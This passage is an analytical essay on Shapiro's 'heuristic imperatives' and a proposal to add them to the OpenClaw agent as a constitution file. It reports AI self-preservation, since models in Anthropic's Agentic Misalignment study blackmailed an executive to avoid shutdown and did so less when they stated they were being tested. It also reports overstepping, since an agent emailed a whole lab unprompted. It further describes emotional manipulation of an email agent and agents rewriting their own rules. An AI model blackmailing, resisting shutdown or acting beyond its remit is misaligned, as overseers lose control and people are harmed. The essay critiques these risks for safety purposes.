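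Shapiro returned to the imperatives because of Clawdbot, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), acts without waiting for instructions. The software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, and it later became OpenClaw. *Clawdbot Attacks!*, which Shapiro posted as daveshap, uses only the name Clawdbot, so he probably wrote it in January 2026.

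Shapiro called Clawdbot the most successful agent framework to date. He thought it lacked an Aspirational Layer, or a "Supreme Court" to judge its decisions. His remedy, which requires no training, was to put the three imperatives in a file called CONSTITUTION.MD.

Text files already control much of what such an agent does. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by a research group at Northeastern University, describes a file called SOUL.md for the agent's personality and values and another, AGENTS.md, for its operating rules. OpenClaw inserts AGENTS.md into the prompt on every turn, including the "heartbeats" that run about every thirty minutes so the agent can act when nobody has written to it. AGENTS.md includes an instruction to read SOUL.md. By this description, a new file called CONSTITUTION.MD would probably do nothing until the user added a line to AGENTS.md instructing the agent to read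 it. The imperatives would then be among the texts that shape each response.

That is much less than ACE's Aspirational Layer, a separate component that watches the agent and can overrule it. Here, the model that does the task also interprets the constitution, and no second model checks its decisions. An OpenClaw agent can also edit its own files, so the agent or an intruder could rewrite the constitution. 404 Media reported that a hacker had shown how easily someone could break into the agent through a backdoor. A user could lock the file and add a separate checker like ETHOS, which would be closer to what Shapiro had in mind.

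The Bau Lab's experience suggests another limit. Its agents write down hard rules because "understanding a principle doesn't guarantee following it". One agent, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The imperatives might not have prevented this, since a friendly introduction arguably increases understanding and hardly causes suffering. Mira needed a more mundane rule, such as asking before contacting strangers.

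Shapiro made a larger claim for the file, writing that the imperatives "create a meta-stable attractor". An attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward, and a metastable one survives small disturbances but not large ones, like a ball in a shallow dip on a hillside that rolls back after a nudge but downhill after a hard push. Shapiro seems to have meant something stronger, since he wrote that agents with the imperatives are more "self-aligning" and that if Clawdbot copied itself, it would make sure its successor was more aligned than it was.

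For that to happen, the agent would have to try to build a better successor, judge correctly what "better" means, and succeed. A small misreading of "prosperity" could pass to the successor and grow with each generation. The nearest thing to a test is Shapiro's twenty-round experiment with Raven, which gives the idea mixed support. The basic GPT-3 model kept returning to the three goals but ended by proposing to revise them. Nobody deliberately steered the model away from the goals to see whether it would return to them.

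As evidence, Shapiro wrote that the AgentForge team had tested the claim "in competitions". He probably meant the hackathon that produced ETHOS, the system that AgentForge's developers recommended. The ETHOS materials contain no test of self-alignment and no scores. Even a good result wouldn't have supported the claim, because ETHOS uses outside agents to correct BabyAGI's outputs rather than giving BabyAGI the imperatives and leaving it to align itself.

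Shapiro invited readers to add the imperatives to Clawdbot and "see for yourself". Nobody seems to have published the results. A fair trial would take little work. Two copies of the agent would run on the same model and do the same week of tasks, but only one would have the file containing the imperatives. Someone who didn't know which copy had the file would then rate what each one did.

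## 2023 to 2026: objections, replies and later evidence

Direct criticism of the imperatives consists of short forum comments, and alignment researchers do not seem to have published a longer critique. Most come from two 2023 threads on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI safety. In *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a user recommended giving an AI the imperatives before any other goal and asked what problems could arise. In *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [April 2023]* (2023), a monthly thread for beginners, someone who had heard nobody else discuss Shapiro's design asked what the consensus on it was.

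Two people who replied to that question had watched a video by Shapiro. Both said he knew the main ideas in the field but was too optimistic. One, who reported working in AI strategy and governance, identified the points where he seemed overconfident. The other said he lacked a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a design will fail and looking for how.

### Ending suffering by ending life

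One commenter described a bad outcome in which the AI is prosperous and all-knowing and there are no people, "hence zero suffering". This is harder to dismiss than GPT-2's proposal to kill everyone in pain, because the AI itself supplies the prosperity and the understanding. Shapiro had once held that Raven could not prosper, but GATO lists machines among the "life forms" that the imperatives should benefit. An AI could therefore count its own prosperity and claim progress on all three goals in a world without people.

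Since the Raven project, Shapiro has answered that the other two goals rule out extermination. Whether they do depends on how much weight each goal gets. The table below uses invented scores for three plans. Plan A might be a program of pain clinics and Plan B a program of schools.

| Plan | Less suffering | Prosperity | Understanding | Total, equal weights | Total, suffering counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
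| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| End all life | 100 | −30 | −30 | 40 | 140 |

With equal weights, B narrowly beats A, but A beats B if suffering counts twice. Reasonable people could disagree about that choice. But ending all life scores highest under both weightings because it removes so much suffering, even though it scores very badly on the other two goals.

Raising the weight on the other two goals can change this. If suffering has a weight of 1 and the other goals each have a weight of *w*, ending all life scores 100 − 60*w* and Plan B scores 4 + 9*w*. Plan B scores higher only when *w* is more than about 1.4. But if ending all life earned 1,000 points for reduced suffering instead of 100, *w* would have to exceed 14. So no fixed set of weights is safe for every case, and Shapiro doesn't specify any weights.

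Raven's original rule, which in effect rejected any plan that harmed even one of the goals, would rule out the third plan. But it would also block a vaccination campaign if the small cost to taxpayers counted as a loss of prosperity. Balancing the goals would allow the campaign, but it again requires deciding how much weight each goal should get.

The best reply is that the imperatives are rules of thumb and should not be added together. Scheibling and Rostcheck, who call Shapiro's scheme the best alignment system currently known, make this case most clearly in an unfinished draft. They argue that three goals in tension force a model to compare solutions and reject any that serves one goal well but undermines the others. They also favor the general wording because, to act on a word such as "suffering", a model has to consider whom an action might hurt, and the answer can change as people's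 needs change.

Shapiro and colleagues also argue that attempts to define a machine's final goals mathematically often fail because the goals are too complex to specify. Peter Eckersley, then at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reached a similar view without discussing Shapiro. He argued that a single score fails when a system has several independent objectives that it cannot convert into one another. He drew on impossibility theorems from ethics, which appear to show that any formal definition of a good outcome for a population will violate some strong moral intuition.

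This is a good argument against the table, but a model that refuses to add scores still has to choose between clinics and schools. If it chooses the schools, it has put their extra prosperity and understanding ahead of the pain the clinics would have relieved. The imperatives don't settle this choice, so the decision comes from whatever the model learned elsewhere. They don't settle the question of extermination either. A current model would almost certainly reject it, but probably because it learned in training that killing is wrong, and it would very likely reject it without the imperatives.

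A more capable machine might also reason its way past the other two goals. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that wishes people well and knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth, and it attributes people's disagreement to an evolved bias in favor of existence. The machine could reach this conclusion without misreading its instructions. The prosperity goal would stop it only while it believed that those beings' lives would be prosperous, and Shapiro wants the machine to keep revising its understanding of words like "prosperity".

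### Knowing a value and holding it

Another commenter pasted the LessWrong post into GPT-4 and asked what problems it had. The answer, reproduced in *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, is a decent critique that covers conflicts between the goals, cultural differences over what prosperity means, and the lack of an agreed measure of progress. It also mentions that an AI might try to reduce suffering "by suppressing information or emotions", or might neglect autonomy, privacy and fairness because the three goals don't mention them.

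This partly supports Shapiro, who had answered the complaint about undefined terms by pointing to GPT-4's grasp of nuance. A model understands the goal of reducing suffering quite well if it can foresee that suppressing emotions would be a perverse way to achieve it. But a commenter in the beginners' thread replied that "understanding is not the same as caring", a distinction Shapiro's answer misses. A skilled con artist also understands suffering, and uses that knowledge to pick victims. The commenter was invoking the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

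Shapiro's best answer is to train the goals into the model, as GATO proposes with its "axiomatic alignment". This is the right kind of reply because it addresses what the model is disposed to do rather than what it can explain. But the result is hard to check, because a model that cares about suffering would answer most test questions the same way as a model that has learned to write what its trainers reward. The two would differ when the second model had something to gain by acting otherwise and expected nobody to notice, and the RLHI project planned no test of that situation.

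By 2026 Shapiro had moved away from this answer. In his post on Clawdbot, he wrote that most people had concentrated on "inner alignment", which he described as whether language models were evil or deceptive. He wanted more attention on "outer alignment", which he described as whether the outcome benefits humans, and he thought a text file could provide it without training. But researchers usually use "outer alignment" to mean specifying the right goal and "inner alignment" to mean getting the model to adopt it. Under either definition, a deceptive model could understand the file perfectly without acting on it.

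Shapiro could still argue that, with many models in use, the well-behaved ones would outnumber and restrain the others. People replying in the beginners' thread raised two doubts about this. First, the number of very powerful systems may matter more than the total number, and rising costs could leave only a few companies, or one, able to build them. Second, even if there were many powerful systems, the ruthless ones might have the advantage, because an AI willing to destroy everything else for a simple goal has less to protect than one that cares about all living beings. Humanity could become "collateral damage" in a fight between them, even if some of the systems were on its side.

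The commenter who worked on governance also questioned Shapiro's use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to show that AI systems with his goals would be good for people. Game theory's predictions hold under particular assumptions, and people in experiments often don't play simple games the way the theory predicts. The commenter preferred to have very few organizations run powerful AI, under international supervision. That is nearly the opposite of GATO's plan, and it risks what Shapiro most wanted to avoid, control by a single group.

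### Inputs that nobody planned for

The most balanced commenter in the first thread thought the imperatives were "a reasonable starting point for present-day AI" and good candidates for a constitution, but also "thoroughly insufficient". The commenter argued that even an entirely correct description of human values in English might not produce acceptable behavior in every case, because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model fail badly although it handles ordinary inputs well. This objection would apply to any written principles. In image recognition, a faint change across a whole picture, too small for a person to notice, can make a program label a panda as a gibbon. An odd story or a string of nonsense characters can have a similar effect on a language model's behavior.

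Shapiro's best reply comes from the design of the ACE framework. He and his colleagues borrowed the computer security practice of "defense in depth", which nests several protections so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. If a strange input causes the layer that carries out tasks to act wrongly, the Aspirational Layer, which never deals with the outside world directly, may still detect the problem.

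That would help against many attacks, but the top layer still reads text from the lower layers, and an attacker can write text meant for it. Suppose an agent handles a law firm's email, and a stranger writes that they will "suffer terribly" unless the agent sends them a client's file today. A rule against sending files to outsiders would forbid this whatever the stranger said. An agent following the imperatives might be persuaded, because it has a standing duty to everyone and can't check the story. GPT-4's list included this kind of manipulation. Vague goals that cover the whole universe are probably easier to exploit than narrow rules, which is a reason to give an agent both.

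### Correction, shutdown and human rights

None of the three imperatives requires a machine to let people correct it or switch it off. One commenter linked to LessWrong's material on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. For example, an agent that runs a hospital's wards can't reduce suffering after the staff turn it off. Unless it has a separate reason to accept the shutdown, the first imperative gives it a reason to avoid being shut down.

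*Benevolent by Design* answers that a machine with good values "simply does not need to be controlled". A benevolent hospital agent would want to know about its mistakes, and the goal of increasing understanding might make it listen to the staff. This is persuasive if the machine's values are already right, but people need the off switch for when the agent has learned something slightly wrong and is confident that the staff are mistaken.

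Shapiro and colleagues want their agents to be "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction. But in their explanation of how the layers help, the top layer, called the Aspirational Layer, monitors the agent and corrects deviations. This protects against a lower layer that strays from the agent's principles, but not against a top layer that misinterprets them.

Ranking the imperatives above human rights makes this worse. Suppose an agent that manages a city's flood defenses concludes that moving a neighborhood inland would prevent suffering and make the residents richer, but the residents refuse to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to choose where to live within a country. An agent that ranked the declaration first would have to persuade the residents, while one that ranked it second could weigh their refusal against the benefits of moving them. Shapiro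 and colleagues would reply that universal principles "underpin" human rights as well as override them, so conflicts should be rare.

The ranking also weakens Scheibling and Rostcheck's case for the imperatives. They want a society in which every participant, human or AI, is "a subject, not an object", with principles that both sides can agree on through negotiation. The imperatives tell a machine to attend to the residents' needs, which is part of treating them as subjects, but they don't require it to wait for the residents' agreement. Scheibling and Rostcheck also praise the scheme for presupposing safety instead of starting from fear, a quality they trace to Shapiro's love of *Star Trek*. The commenter who wanted a security mindset objected to the same quality.

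The blog post *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* looked to institutions for the missing element. It quotes a 2022 paper by Korinek and Balwit, who were concerned about AI systems that harm society, such as social networks that increase polarization. They proposed creating governance institutions to deal with such failures. Shapiro shares their concern for people other than the user, but he gives most of the responsibility for those people to the AI itself.

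### Tests of written principles

Nobody has published a controlled test of the imperatives, but researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tested similar ideas. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn good behavior from one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles and developers use those judgments as the training signal. The largest models trained on the single principle became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

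This is the best evidence for Shapiro's general approach. It suggests that a large enough model can work out how to behave sensibly from a few undefined words, as he expected. But the researchers trained the models on the principle, so the result doesn't carry over to an agent that reads its principles from a text file. They also measured what models wrote in conversation, and a model that expresses no interest in power there may still take it when a task offers the chance.

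A second Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), examined conduct more directly. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices with access to company email. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The models often noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead anyway, which closely resembles the gap between understanding and caring that the LessWrong commenter described.

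The researchers then told the models in the prompt not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage. Blackmail became much less common but did not stop. These instructions described the forbidden act almost exactly, while the imperatives don't mention blackmail. It would be surprising if "reduce suffering in the universe" worked better in the same prompt, although nobody has tried it. The study is therefore a serious problem for the claim that a constitution file makes agents "self-aligning".

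The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the models are now more than a year old, so we can't infer from the percentages how current systems behave. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 percent of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (about 7 percent). The simple trial of Clawdbot with and without the imperatives is therefore harder to interpret than it looks, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better for that reason alone.

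### Broad values with human oversight

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude resembles Shapiro's proposal in one respect, which is that it relies mostly on broad values and judgment, with only a few absolute prohibitions. There is no evidence that Shapiro influenced it. It is also far longer than Shapiro's six words, and much of it is explanation. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post on AI safety, welcomes the explanation because a capable model that knows the reasons for a decision should be able to apply them to unfamiliar situations and should be less likely to abandon the decision on reflection. The prompt recommended on LessWrong gives a model Shapiro's three goals without reasons, so if the model encountered Metzinger's argument against existence, it would have to find its own grounds for rejecting it.

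The larger difference is that the ACE framework has no protection for human oversight comparable to Anthropic's. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to place a very high priority on not undermining legitimate oversight, generally above its other ethical values. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to escape correction. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could leave a model with mistaken values that it cannot detect.

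Oversight can also lead to harm. If the hospital agent were right and the staff wrong, an agent that followed Anthropic's approach would protest and then let the staff turn it off, and some patients might suffer. In his book, Shapiro treats such restraint as a leash. The restraint is worth the risk as long as nobody can reliably tell from outside whether the agent or the staff are mistaken.

It is also unclear whether any document can secure this. *What Even Is This Timeline*, another forum post, expresses doubt that describing an AI's personality in ordinary language has much to do with "the kind of alignment that matters in the long run". It still says the wording deserves care, since companies are writing such documents. The same doubt applies to a rule about accepting shutdown, because a model can understand the rule without adopting it.
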